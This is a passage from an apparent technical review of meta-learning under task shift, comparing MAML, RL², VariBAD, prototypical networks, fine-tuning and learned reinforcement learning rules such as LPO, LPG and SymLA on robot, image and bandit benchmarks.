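R_adapted is the return of the meta-trained agent after it has adapted to the new task. R_untrained is the return of the same kind of agent with random weights, and R_scratch is the return that agent reaches after ordinary training on the new task alone. Suppose the untrained agent gets −100 and ordinary training raises this to −20. A meta-trained agent that reaches −36 then scores 64/80, or 0.80. One that reaches −139 scores −39/80, or −0.49, which means it does worse than the untrained agent.

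The table shows scores averaged over all pairs in which the training and test regions differ. "Continued" means that gradient descent kept updating all the agent's weights during the test.

| Learner | Navigation | Navigation, sparse reward | Cheetah speed | Cheetah speed to direction | Cheetah to ant and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL² | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
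| RL², continued | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, continued | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

With fixed weights, the two implicit learners mostly failed. Geometry can explain their negative scores on navigation. If the goal is at the right edge, an agent that goes straight to the left edge ends up two units away from it, while one that moves back and forth around the centre is only one unit away. MAML did far better everywhere except under sparse reward, in line with its advantage on unfamiliar sine curves.

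But MAML's scores look better on this scale than they are, because an ordinary agent that starts from random weights, with no meta-training, scores 1 on every task by definition. MAML's 0.99 on cheetah speeds therefore means that meta-training did no lasting harm, and its 0.80 on navigation means that meta-training left it somewhat worse off than starting from random weights.

Where meta-training helped, it saved time. Xiong and colleagues compared how long each agent took to reach its best performance with how long ordinary training took. For the cheetah, they found that, as a rough rule, meta-training saves time for MAML and both continued agents if the new speed is closer to the training speed than to zero. An agent trained on speeds around 1.5 thus learns speeds around 2.5 faster than it would from scratch, but for one trained to run backwards at about 2.5, starting from scratch would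 be faster when the target is a slow forward speed of about 0.5. On navigation, the continued versions of RL² and VariBAD were slower than ordinary training in most cases.

### Continued gradient training as a repair

In the repair shown in the table, gradient descent updates the whole recurrent network of RL², or both the task-identifying network and the policy of VariBAD, after each episode on the new task. VariBAD's score rose from −0.20 to 0.91 on navigation and from −0.05 to 0.99 on cheetah speeds, so it matched or beat MAML on both. Xiong and colleagues suggest that VariBAD gained more than RL² on most tasks because dividing the work between two networks makes learning easier.

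A person specified the procedure that repaired these agents, so the repaired agents are hybrids, with a hand-written learning rule on top of a learned one. MAML seems to have outperformed the unrepaired agents mostly because it could change its weights, since VariBAD did about as well once it could do the same. MAML kept a clear lead over VariBAD only when the robot's body changed.

Another part of the study supports this reading. Xiong and colleagues continued meta-training all three learners on many tasks from the new region, instead of adapting each agent to a single new task, and then tested them on further tasks from that region. They compare this to a self-driving car that has learned to adapt to the cities of one country and now has to do so in another. VariBAD scored higher than MAML in every environment, with 0.99 against 0.70 on navigation and 1.05 against 0.80 on cheetah speeds,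 although MAML had twice as many steps on navigation. RL² also beat MAML everywhere except between the cheetah and the ant.

The repair requires someone to notice that the task is unfamiliar and switch the updates on. Leaving them on all the time made VariBAD less stable on familiar tasks, where its performance sometimes dipped.

### When no reward arrives

MAML's score of 0.00 on sparse navigation shows what consistency leaves out. In its basic form, the gradient that MAML follows is

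average over episodes of (return × ∇ log probability of the actions taken)

Actions that led to a high return become more likely. If every return is zero, the whole expression is zero and the weights do not change. Meta-training had taught MAML to look for goals in one direction. When the goal was elsewhere, it kept searching in that direction, where there was no reward. Xiong and colleagues confirmed that the gradients of all its weights stayed at zero throughout the test. More data of this kind would not have helped, because walks in the wrong direction contain no information about a goal elsewhere.

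The learned bias in the starting weights caused this failure, and gradient descent could not undo it. Agents with random weights lacked this bias and improved with ordinary training, so they must have found the goal at least some of the time.

The continued versions of RL² and VariBAD did better, at 0.42 and 0.29, partly by luck. In VariBAD, the task-identifying network also learns to predict the next state, so it can learn even without reward. As this network changes, the policy receives different inputs and the agent starts to wander. VariBAD also trains a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and updating the critic disturbs the policy too. In a plot by Xiong and colleagues, an agent trained on goals to the left followed one fixed route to the left until the gradient updates began, then moved at random and sometimes ended up on the right. MAML had no such components to disturb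 its policy.

### A few episodes against thousands

The learners in the table had very different amounts of practice on each new task. MAML and the continued agents had two million steps in navigation (20,000 episodes) and cheetah-speed (10,000 episodes), and five or ten million in the other environments. RL² and VariBAD in their ordinary form had only a few episodes, which is all they normally need. The experiment therefore compares MAML's performance after very long practice with the implicit learners' performance after very little. It doesn't include MAML's score after a few episodes, and it doesn't rule out that the implicit learners would improve over thousands of episodes with fixed weights, although nothing in their design suggests that they would.

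The scores also don't show which learner performs best, because each one is relative to the method's own baseline. Suppose ordinary training takes one kind of agent from −400 to −200 and another kind from −400 to −50. A score of 0.99 for the first kind means a return of −202, while a score of 0.60 for the second means −190, so the second agent runs better despite its much lower score. Xiong and colleagues chose relative scores because the methods use different networks and training algorithms, which makes a direct comparison of returns unfair.

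In their review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) report nearly the opposite result. They write that on unfamiliar cheetah speeds MAML reached a return of only −500, while memory-based agents reached about −100. The comparison comes from Melo (2022), *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners*, which introduced an agent called TrMRL. TrMRL works like RL² but uses a transformer over its most recent steps instead of a recurrent network. Melo plotted the returns without giving figures in the text, so the numbers are readings from a graph. The −100 figure fits TrMRL best. Elsewhere in the review, Hoppmann and Scholz put RL² at about −150 and VariBAD anywhere between −100 and −300.

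Melo trained the agents on target speeds from 0 to 3 and tested them on 20 speeds between 3 and 4. TrMRL's weights were frozen, and the agents had only a few episodes to adapt. Six episodes of 200 steps, the length that Xiong and colleagues used for running, would come to 1,200 steps instead of two million. MAML's guarantee doesn't help with so little experience. TrMRL needed only about 20 steps to reach its best performance on familiar speeds. Melo explains that so few steps are enough because the reward depends on the gap between the current speed and the target. A cheetah that runs at 2 and is off by 1 must have a target of either 1 or 3, and a few more steps show which.

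The shift was also milder than most that Xiong and colleagues tested. The new speeds began where the training speeds ended, and no agent had to turn round. Xiong and colleagues found that RL² and VariBAD could partly adapt to small changes in speed, so the two sets of results are compatible. An implicit agent does better after a few episodes on a task close to the training tasks, while an explicit agent that receives some reward along the way does better after thousands of episodes on a distant task.

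Even the result on nearby speeds may involve less learning than it seems. Suppose that the reward at each step is minus the gap between actual and target speed, and that an episode has 200 steps. A return of −100 then means an average gap of 0.5. The targets between 3 and 4 average 3.5, so an agent that always ran at 3, the fastest speed in its training, would get about −100. An agent could therefore get such a return by choosing the nearest familiar task, without learning a new one. This rough calculation ignores any other terms in the reward and the time it takes to speed up, so it can't establish what TrMRL did.

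By the same arithmetic, MAML's −500 means an average gap of 2.5. MAML was already behind on familiar speeds, with about −150 against −25 for the memory-based agents, which Hoppmann and Scholz attribute to weaker overall performance rather than slower adaptation. But its return also fell more when the speeds changed, by 350 compared with about 75 for TrMRL. Melo's experiment thus supports both readings of Woerner and colleagues' claim when the agent has only a few episodes to adapt and the new speeds are close to the training speeds.

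### Between the training tasks and beyond them

More recent work has looked at where new tasks lie relative to the old ones. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) trained agents on stored recordings of 20 tasks per environment. ("Temporal consistency" means that the agent's predictions of future states agree with the states that follow, which is a different idea from the guarantee above.) A network turns each recorded step into a code, and the average of the codes describes the task to the policy. On a new task, the description starts at zero and changes with every step while the weights stay fixed, so the agent is algorithm-implicit.

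In some environments, the test tasks filled gaps between the training tasks. The cheetah trained on speeds from −10 to −6, −2 to 2 and 6 to 10, and was tested on speeds from the two gaps. In others, the test tasks went beyond the training range. A two-legged walker trained on speeds from 2 to 4.5 and torso lengths from 0.2 to 0.4, and was tested at slower and faster speeds with shorter and longer torsos. The table gives the average returns of the agent that Nakhaei and colleagues proposed when it had no earlier practice on the test task.

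| Environment | Position of the new tasks | Return on familiar kinds of tasks | Return on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | In the gaps | 706 | 756 |
| Finger, speed | In the gaps | 943 | 948 |
| Walker, speed | In the gaps | 786 | 773 |
| Cheetah, length and speed | Beyond the range | 935 | 866 |
| Finger, length and speed | Beyond the range | 972 | 887 |
| Walker, length and speed | Beyond the range | 937 | 788 |
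| Ant, direction | Beyond the range | 756 | 411 |

The agent lost almost nothing in the gaps, even though the gaps were as wide as the training ranges around them. Beyond the range, it lost between 7% and 16% in the environments that varied length and speed. The ant's loss of 46% is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. Its training directions covered the full circle, from −π to π, and the test angles extended past that range to 1.5π in both directions. An angle of 1.2π points the same way as −0.8π, so the test, as listed, contained no new directions. The test angles all point into the backward half of the circle, and perhaps that half is harder.

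New kinds of task were much harder than new speeds or lengths. On Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm, Nakhaei and colleagues trained the agent on 10 environments, such as opening a door or pressing a button, and tested it on five others. It succeeded in 84% of attempts in the training environments and 15% in the new ones. With 45 training environments, the figures were 59% and 24%. More variety in training apparently helped with unfamiliar tasks, though the two test figures are not strictly comparable because each version of the benchmark has its own five test environments.

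Nakhaei and colleagues didn't test an agent like MAML, so their results show how well an implicit learner can handle tasks outside its training set but not whether an explicit one would do better. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lacks this comparison. Its agent, MetaSTAR, reached high returns within its first episode on tasks outside the training distribution. MetaSTAR practises inside a learned model of its environment and uses cautious estimates of future reward, which keep it from overrating actions it has little data on.

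The agent in *METTA* (October 2026) has a neural memory that it updates with gradient steps during each episode, and a slower component that gathers evidence across episodes. This means nobody has to notice that a task is unfamiliar and start further training. The agent's gains were especially large on families of Meta-World tasks that were absent from its training, where Nakhaei and colleagues' fixed-weight agent had the most trouble.

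## Few-shot image classifiers moved to unfamiliar kinds of images

Several studies of image classification have found that MAML and prototypical networks do badly when the test images look unlike the training images, and that ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning does better. Researchers often cite these studies as evidence that explicit meta-learners fail under task shift. In pretraining, a network learns to sort photographs into all the training classes at once, without support sets or queries. In fine-tuning, the network gets a new output layer and trains on the new task's support set by gradient descent. Some researchers train the whole network, while others train only the new layer and freeze the layers below it, whose outputs are called features.

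### From everyday objects to birds

In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared pretraining with four meta-learners, using the same networks and the same random cropping, flipping and recolouring of the training images. The meta-learners were MAML, a prototypical network, a matching network (which compares the query with each support example) and a relation network (which replaces the distance formula with a small trained network). After pretraining, they froze the features and trained a new output layer for 100 steps.

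They trained each learner once on miniImageNet and once on bird photographs from CUB, then tested both versions on bird species that neither had seen. The table gives accuracy in percent on five-way five-shot tasks with an 18-layer network.

| Learner | Trained on birds | Trained on miniImageNet | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, new output layer | 82.9 | 65.6 | 17.3 |
| Prototypical network | 86.6 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
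| Relation network | 84.1 | 57.7 | 26.3 |
| Matching network | 84.5 | 53.1 | 31.4 |
| MAML | 83.5 | 51.3 | 32.1 |

All four meta-learners were more accurate than the pretrained network after training on birds, but less accurate than it after training on miniImageNet. The test species are the same in both columns, so the drops in accuracy can't come from birds being harder to tell apart than everyday objects. MAML lost nearly twice as many points as the pretrained network and had the lowest accuracy.

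The relation network leaves more of its procedure to meta-training than the prototypical network does, yet it lost slightly more accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. This is weak evidence against the idea that learned procedures cope better with such shifts.

Chen and colleagues think the meta-learners adapted too little. To test this, they let MAML take 100 gradient steps on each new task instead of a few, and they gave the matching network a new output layer trained on the support set. Both became much more accurate on birds. Giving the prototypical network a new output layer in the same way could make it less accurate when the shift was small.

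### Crops, satellite pictures, skin and X-rays

Birds and buses both appear in ordinary colour photographs. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) used four kinds of images that are progressively less like these. Photographs of diseased crops are specialised but still natural images. Satellite pictures lack perspective, close-ups of skin lesions lack perspective and natural scenes, and chest X-rays lack perspective, natural scenes and colour.

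All the learners trained on miniImageNet with a ten-layer network. The table shows accuracy in percent on five-way five-shot tasks, where random guessing would score 20. The features in the first row come from a network with random weights, and only the output layer is trained.

| Learner | Crops | Satellite | Skin | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, new output layer | 69.7 | 58.0 | 37.9 | 21.8 |
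| Relation network | 69.0 | 61.3 | 39.4 | 23.0 |
| MAML | 78.1 | 71.7 | 40.1 | 23.5 |
| Prototypical network | 79.7 | 73.3 | 39.6 | 24.1 |
| Pretraining, frozen features | 87.5 | 75.7 | 43.6 | 25.4 |
| Pretraining, whole network fine-tuned | 89.3 | 79.1 | 48.1 | 26.0 |

Fine-tuning the whole pretrained network did best on all four kinds of image. The relation network did slightly worse on images of crops than random features with a new output layer, so its meta-training on everyday objects did not help it there.

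Two of the study's summary figures exaggerate the gap between meta-learning and fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues report an average of 38.75% for MAML over the whole benchmark, which also includes tasks with 20 and 50 shots. But MAML ran out of memory at 50 shots, and the average counts the four missing results as zeros. Over the other eight results, MAML and the prototypical network both averaged 58.1%, against 64.5% for fine-tuning the whole network. In the abstract, they also report that meta-learning fell 12.8 points short of fine-tuning, but the shortfall for prototypical networks was about 7.5 points over the full benchmark.

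No method worked well on chest X-rays, and much larger pretrained models have not solved the problem. With five examples per class, *Florence* (2021) reports 97.7% accuracy on images of crops but 29.3% on X-rays. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026).

Guo and colleagues also tried different classifiers on top of the pretrained network. On satellite pictures with five examples per class, a class-average rule like that of a prototypical network scored 82.2%, and an ordinary linear output layer scored 79.1%. With 50 examples per class, the linear layer scored 91.3% and the class-average rule 88.2%. They suggest that a single average describes a class poorly once there are enough examples to reveal several clusters, as with the red and green apples. The built-in assumption helped when examples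 of the new task, rather than training tasks, were scarce, and hurt when they were plentiful.

Later comparisons also mostly favored fine-tuning over MAML. *Lessons learned from the NeurIPS 2021 MetaDL challenge* (2022) reports that fine-tuning without meta-learning dominated the competition. In *Meta-Album* (2023), a collection of image datasets from many fields, fine-tuning beat MAML and matching networks. It also narrowly beat prototypical networks on one-shot tasks across fields.

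### What MAML's training rewards

MAML may do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of images partly because of the features it learns. Huisman notes that pretraining produces weights that already classify the training images well, whereas MAML's starting weights can classify poorly as long as a few gradient steps on a familiar task improve them enough.

Huisman illustrates this with a single weight x and two tasks. The first task has the loss 1.3(x − 5)², which is lowest at x = 5. The second task's loss is lowest at x = 100 but nearly flat below x = 50. Ordinary training on both tasks follows the steeper slope of the first and settles near 5, where gradient steps are too small to learn the second. With 25 steps per task, MAML learns a starting value of about 85. The first task's loss is high there, but gradient descent can reach both 5 and 100 from that value.

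MAML's starting weights help as long as new tasks resemble the training tasks. Under a larger shift, a few training steps from those weights may not produce a useful classifier. Pretraining at least selects for features that separate many classes directly. MAML also changes its features little during a task. Huisman cites earlier work showing that, on image benchmarks, most of MAML's adaptation happens in the last layer.

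Huisman ran three experiments to test how far MAML specialises. In the first, Huisman replaced MAML's learned output layer with a random one just before each new miniImageNet task. Accuracy fell and did not fully recover even after hundreds of gradient steps. Part of MAML's advantage on familiar tasks therefore comes from an output layer trained to adapt quickly. Fine-tuning, by contrast, replaces the trained output layer with a new one.

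The second experiment varied the number of examples per class in MAML's training tasks, while the test tasks always had one. The more examples MAML trained with, the worse it did on the one-shot tests. Apparently, it learned to avoid overfitting to very small support sets only if the support sets in training were equally small.

In the third experiment, Huisman froze each learner's features and trained a new output layer to distinguish all the test classes at once, using 60% of their images. Accuracy on the other 40% measures how well the features distinguish classes the learner wasn't trained on. Pretrained features did best in every setting, and MAML's features got worse as the network got deeper.

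However, the third experiment doesn't establish that narrow features cause MAML's failures. Across the learners, the correlation between this measure and few-shot accuracy was weak to moderate, between 0.07 and 0.53. For MAML trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds, it was −0.85, so runs with less informative features tended to do better. Each correlation for a single learner uses only 15 runs, with three networks. Huisman considers a lack of varied features a possible explanation for failure under shift but acknowledges that no general correlation supports it.

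### The features or the procedure

Fine-tuning, which performs best in these studies, is also a hand-written procedure, so it is as algorithm-explicit as the methods it outperforms. MAML and whole-network fine-tuning both use gradient descent on the support set but start from different weights. If one succeeds where the other fails, the cause seems to be the learned weights rather than the hand-written rule.

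The two procedures differ in length, which weakens this argument. MAML usually takes a few steps, while Guo and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 passes through the support set. A prototypical network doesn't change its features at all, so its designers have in effect assumed that the learned features will suit every new task. Woerner and colleagues warn about this kind of built-in assumption, and the improvement in MAML after 100 steps supports the objection.

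In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) separated the two explanations by combining many ways of training features with many ways of adapting to a new task. They tested the combinations on nine image datasets, including aircraft, fungi, traffic signs and quick drawings. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of some of the combinations on five-way five-shot tasks. The four-layer and 12-layer networks were trained on miniImageNet, and the 50-layer network was trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

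| Source of the features | Class averages, features frozen | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, 4 layers | 51.4 | 60.9 |
| Pretraining, 4 layers | 58.5 | 65.1 |
| Prototypical network, 12 layers | 63.7 | 74.2 |
| Pretraining, 12 layers | 67.0 | 74.9 |
| Prototypical network, 50 layers | 68.4 | 78.4 |
| Pretraining, 50 layers | 79.0 | 84.9 |

A prototypical network with 12 layers scored 63.7%. Replacing its features with pretrained ones, while keeping the class-average rule, added 3.3 points. Keeping its features and fine-tuning the network instead added 10.5 points, so most of this network's shortfall came from the procedure. With 50 layers, each change added about 10 points, so the features and the procedure mattered about equally.

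Fine-tuning also partly made up for weaker features. With four layers, the lead of pretrained features shrank from 7.2 points under the class-average rule to 4.2 after fine-tuning. With 12 layers, it shrank from 3.3 points to 0.7.

Luo and colleagues also tested MAML's features. With a 12-layer network and the class-average rule, these features scored 59.7%, below both other kinds. They scored 73.1% after fine-tuning, but that figure is inflated and can't be compared fairly with the others, because MAML's network used statistics of the query images as well as the support set.

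The reply about fixed procedures is therefore largely right for prototypical networks. It is also consistent with another finding by Luo and colleagues. On familiar kinds of photographs, fine-tuning had no significant advantage over the more rigid procedures with one or five examples per class, but its advantage grew when the tasks came from quick drawings. Using the features without adapting them hurts performance more as the images become less like those used in training, much as Woerner and colleagues claim.

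But the more flexible procedure is explicit too. It helped because it could change the features, which an implicit learner can't necessarily do. A transformer that reads the outputs of a frozen image network can't change that network during a task, only how it uses the features. Chen, Guo and Luo and their colleagues didn't test a transformer of this kind. Woerner and colleagues later tested such a transformer against linear probes and prototype heads, which are explicit classifiers on ready-made features.

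Fine-tuning takes far more computation per task than averaging a few feature vectors. Luo and colleagues found that it works even with one image per class if the lower layers learn much more slowly than the output layer, although researchers had long believed that it would overfit to a handful of images. With features from a pretrained 12-layer network, it raised one-shot accuracy from 51.4% to 54.7%.

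Some researchers have combined meta-learned weights with longer fine-tuning. In *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning*, Cai and Shen (2020) used first-order MAML to prepare certain layers for fine-tuning, and their system averaged 73.78% on Guo and colleagues' benchmark. It is unclear how much the meta-learning contributed, because the system also included an ordinary pretrained model and extra data augmentation. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (2022) fine-tuned both meta-learned and pretrained networks for 50 passes. The meta-learned networks, which had an extra module to make their features more varied, were consistently more accurate on unfamiliar datasets.

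### Small networks and earthquakes

Meta-learners have also outperformed pretraining on unfamiliar kinds of images. Chen and colleagues trained a four-layer network on handwritten characters from Omniglot, leaving out the Latin alphabet, and tested it on Latin letters and digits. With one example per class, the pretrained network scored 63.9%, MAML 72.0%, the prototypical network 70.4% and the relation network 75.6%. With five examples, all four scored between 86% and 89%. The researchers didn't use data augmentation in this test and think the pretrained network had overfitted to its training characters.

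The size of the network may matter too. In Huisman's experiments with a four-layer network, MAML gave the best one-shot results in every setting, including the tests across datasets. Huisman suggests that a small network lacks the capacity for features that serve every training task directly, so it gains more from training that prepares it to adapt.

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, compared MAML with pretraining on 21 image benchmarks, using the same network for both and training until neither improved further. They tested each learner on the benchmark it had trained on, so the study says little about shift. It does show that pretraining isn't always better. They measured the gap by the effect size

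d = (average accuracy of pretraining − average accuracy of MAML) / standard deviation across tasks

Pretraining led by about 0.09 on benchmarks whose tasks varied little, and MAML led by about 0.1 on the more varied ones. Both differences are very small. The gaps on single datasets were much larger, with pretraining ahead by 1.2 on flowers and MAML ahead by 0.7 or more on aircraft.

In *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (January 2026), Myren, Parikh and Klein gave both methods the same fine-tuning under a deliberate shift, using seismic recordings instead of images. They trained networks to tell whether a five-second recording contains an earthquake signal or only noise. They created 243 tasks, each by simulating signals under a different combination of conditions, such as the layers of rock and the frequency of the source, and adding real noise. They held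 out 102 tasks that differed from the rest and made 35 more from real earthquake recordings.

They compared conventional training with first-order MAML and with Reptile, a simpler relative of it. Reptile trains on a task by ordinary gradient descent, which takes the weights from θ to θ′, and then moves the starting weights part of the way there:

θ ← θ + ε(θ′ − θ)

All the networks were then fine-tuned for up to 20 rounds on a few examples of each new task. On the real earthquakes, where the shift was greatest, the two meta-learners matched or beat conventional training in most conditions. They also adapted in fewer rounds and overfitted less. Their lead was clearest with small networks and little data, and mostly disappeared with larger networks and more data.

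The largest of these networks had only about 274,000 weights, less than a fifth as many as the 12-layer network that Miranda and colleagues used, so the result fits the pattern of MAML doing well in small networks. It also shows that explicit meta-learning needn't be a handicap under a strong shift. But when data were plentiful, a network trained from scratch on the new task did better on the real earthquakes than any of the pretrained or meta-trained networks. Xiong and colleagues similarly found that a simulated robot agent without meta-training could catch up with MAML or overtake it after enough practice.

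### Diverse tasks or similar ones

If narrow training is part of the problem, more varied training should help. Luo and colleagues tested this by pretraining on different amounts of ImageNet. Extra images of the same classes soon stopped helping, but extra classes kept reducing the error on most of the unfamiliar datasets. The error followed a power law,

error ≈ c × K⁻ᵇ

where K is the number of training classes and c and b are constants. If b were 0.2, for example, doubling the number of classes would cut the error by about 13%. Prototypical networks followed the same kind of curve. They kept up with ordinary pretraining on small training sets but fell behind on larger ones, possibly because each of their training tasks asks them to distinguish only a few classes at a time.

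On handwritten characters and skin lesions, however, the error first fell and then rose as ImageNet training increased. A simple prototypical network trained on other handwritten characters makes almost no errors on new ones. Training on more classes of photographs evidently taught the ImageNet-trained network distinctions that were useless for handwriting.

Myren and colleagues similarly found that the training tasks' similarity to the test tasks predicted the results better than their diversity did. They arranged the tasks in a tree by similarity, using the features that networks had learned for each task. In some runs they drew all tasks equally often, and in others they gave each branch of the tree equal weight, which increased diversity by making unusual tasks appear more often. The greater diversity lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks, where it had shifted training towards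 tasks unlike the test tasks. It raised accuracy on the real earthquakes, where it had shifted training towards tasks more like the test tasks.

The experiment changed only how often existing tasks appeared, so it doesn't show what effect new kinds of training task would have had. The similarity measure is also imperfect. The real earthquakes scored as moderately similar to the simulated tasks, but the networks adapted to them more slowly than that score would suggest. Choosing similar training tasks also requires already knowing roughly what the new tasks will be.

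## Reinforcement learning rules with different amounts of hand-made structure

In meta-training, MAML learns only its starting weights, while RL² learns almost its whole procedure. Many designs are possible between these two, because a reinforcement learning algorithm has several parts and a designer can replace any of them with a trained network. Researchers have replaced the penalty on large changes, the optimiser or the whole update rule. The resulting systems train a new agent from random weights over a long lifetime, instead of adapting an experienced one in a few episodes. A task is then a whole game or simulated robot, and task shift means moving to a different one.

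### From a learned penalty to a learned agent

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used hand-written algorithm. It makes actions more likely if they did better than average, but limits how much the policy gains from a large change in one update. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its advantage, which is how much better it did than the policy's average in that situation. PPO maximises the average over recent actions of

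r A − max(0, (r − clip(r)) A)

where clip(r) is r kept between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose A is 1 and the old probability was 10%. Raising it to 15% makes r equal to 1.5, so the first term is 1.5, the penalty is 0.3 and the result is 1.2. Raising it to only 12% also gives 1.2, so the agent gains nothing by going further.

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, kept everything in PPO except the penalty, which they replaced with a small network that takes r and A as its inputs. They called the result LPO, for "learnt policy optimisation". A theorem guarantees that algorithms of this form keep improving and reach the best policy, provided that the penalty is never negative and that both the penalty and its slope are zero at r = 1. The network meets these conditions whatever its weights are, so meta-training can't break the guarantee. (The theorem assumes exact calculations,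 which a real agent only approximates.)

Lu and colleagues also started the network near PPO's penalty, and found that this improved its performance and its generalisation to other environments. LPO did better than PPO on simulated robots, including some that were not in its meta-training. They then studied the trained network and wrote a formula with similar features, which also beat PPO.

OPEN ("optimisation for plasticity, exploration and non-stationarity") keeps PPO's objective, including the penalty, and learns the optimiser. It uses the same small network to update every weight. For each weight, the network receives the current value, the gradient, six running averages of past gradients and information about the state of training, such as how active the weight's neuron is (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*).

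Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, left more to meta-training. In their system, LPG ("learned policy gradient"), the agent outputs its action probabilities and a list y of 30 numbers that have no meaning to begin with. A recurrent network works backwards through 20 steps of experience and produces a number π̂ and a target ŷ for each step. The agent's weights then move in the direction

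π̂ ∇ log π(a|s) − c ∇ D(y, ŷ)

The first term makes the action a that the agent took in state s more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second moves y towards its target, where D measures the difference between them and c is a constant. In a hand-written algorithm of this type, π̂ would be the advantage and y an estimate of future reward. LPG instead learned how to use both, and its y came to encode something like future reward.

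LPG was trained on three kinds of toy environment, with five variations of each. Two kinds were grid worlds, with objects in fixed or random places, and the third was a chain of steps in which the first action determined a reward at the end. The rule then transferred to some Atari games, which look nothing like grid worlds. This is possible because LPG receives only the reward, the discount factor, the agent's predictions, the probability of the chosen action and a signal that the episode has ended. It never receives the observations or the names of the actions.

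RL² has the least hand-made structure of these methods, with one recurrent network that both acts and learns. SymLA, a black-box learner with a built-in symmetry, leaves slightly less to meta-training.

| System | What a person fixes | What meta-training supplies |
|---|---|---|
| LPO | All of PPO except the penalty, and the conditions on the penalty | The penalty |
| OPEN | PPO's objective, one rule for all weights | How each weight changes |
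| LPG | Gradient updates, a short list of inputs | The targets, and what the agent predicts |
| SymLA | One rule for all connections, the routes between them | The rule |
| RL² | A recurrent network and its inputs | Everything else |

### When the first arm always pays more

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, use a two-armed bandit (a slot machine with two levers) to explain the risk at the black-box end. In every training task, the first arm pays much more than the second, so RL² learns to pull the first arm whatever rewards it receives. That is the best possible behaviour on the training tasks, but RL² learns nothing about each new machine it plays.

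To put invented numbers on this, let the better arm pay one coin with probability 0.9 and the worse arm with probability 0.1. An agent that always pulls the first arm collects about 90 coins in 100 pulls if the first arm is the better one, and about 10 if it is the worse one. Compare a simple rule that treats the arms alike: choose the first pull at random, stay with an arm after a coin, and switch after no coin. From the second pull on, this agent is on the better arm with probability 0.9, because a good arm keeps it nine times in ten and a bad arm sends it away nine times in ten. Its average per pull is then

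0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

so it collects about 82 coins, whichever arm is better. Symmetry costs it 8 coins on the familiar machines and saves it 72 on the reversed ones. In this example, the built-in assumption is a handicap on familiar tasks and a protection on different ones, which is the reverse of what Woerner and colleagues warn about.

Ordinary policy gradients have the same symmetry. Give each arm b a score z, and let the probabilities p depend on the scores. After a pull that pays R, the basic policy gradient rule is

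z_b ← z_b + α R (c_b − p_b)

where α is the step size and c is 1 for the arm just pulled and 0 for the other. The formula is the same for both arms. If the scores start equal, only rewards can separate them. In RL², by contrast, each unit of memory has its own trained weights, so the network can treat the first arm as special.

Kirsch and colleagues count MAML among the symmetric learners, and its update rule is symmetric. But the argument also requires that the agent's starting weights favour neither arm, and MAML learns those weights. If they initially made the agent choose the first arm 99% of the time, it would rarely try the second and might take a long time to learn that the arms had been swapped.

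Training RL² on tasks where the better arm is first as often as it is second could also remove the problem, because RL² would then have to use the rewards to tell which arm is better. In the researchers' bandit experiments, each arm was equally likely to be the better one, and RL² and SymLA performed about equally well.

### Symmetry in a black box

SymLA, short for "symmetric learning agents", applies VSML's shared rule to reinforcement learning. Its tiny LSTMs connect the entries of the observation to the actions, as VSML's connect pixels to labels. Each LSTM also receives the last reward, a signal that shows whether the agent has just taken the action that LSTM connects to, and messages summed across all entries and across all actions, so that the LSTMs can coordinate. Because the LSTMs share their parameters and start with random memories, SymLA has to learn from experience what each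 entry and action does. If a new task has more actions, the program adds more copies of the LSTM.

This lets SymLA handle bandits with a different number of arms, which RL² can't do. After training on eight arms, it earned 17 fewer coins in 100 pulls on twelve-arm bandits than it would have by always pulling the best arm. Training on twelve arms gave the same result. But training only on two arms produced a specialised strategy that transferred badly.

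The next test used three classic control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart. Kirsch and colleagues trained SymLA and RL² with the observations and actions in their usual order, then shuffled the order. SymLA performed as well as before, while RL² failed.

They also built a grid world in which a heart gave a reward of +1 and a trap gave −1. RL² learned during meta-training that hearts are good, and went straight for them from its first episode. SymLA's reward started at around zero, and it had to find out which object to collect. When the researchers swapped the rewards, RL² kept collecting hearts and lost points, while SymLA learned the new rewards as it had learned the old ones. Before the swap, RL² had earned more than SymLA, for the same reason that the biased agent earns more on familiar slot machines.

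The symmetry covers all these shifts, since swapping the heart and the trap amounts to swapping two inputs. In a harder test, the systems were trained on a grid world and then had to balance a pole. SymLA improved with experience on the pole, while RL² did not. For this test the designers also helped through the training data, passing the observations through a new random projection in each lifetime, much as GPICL's designers did with digits.

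SymLA's symmetry takes a lot of compute. If it had one LSTM for every weight in RL², SymLA would run 256 times slower than RL², although it may need far fewer LSTMs than that.

### Evolved networks, formulas and a language model's proposals

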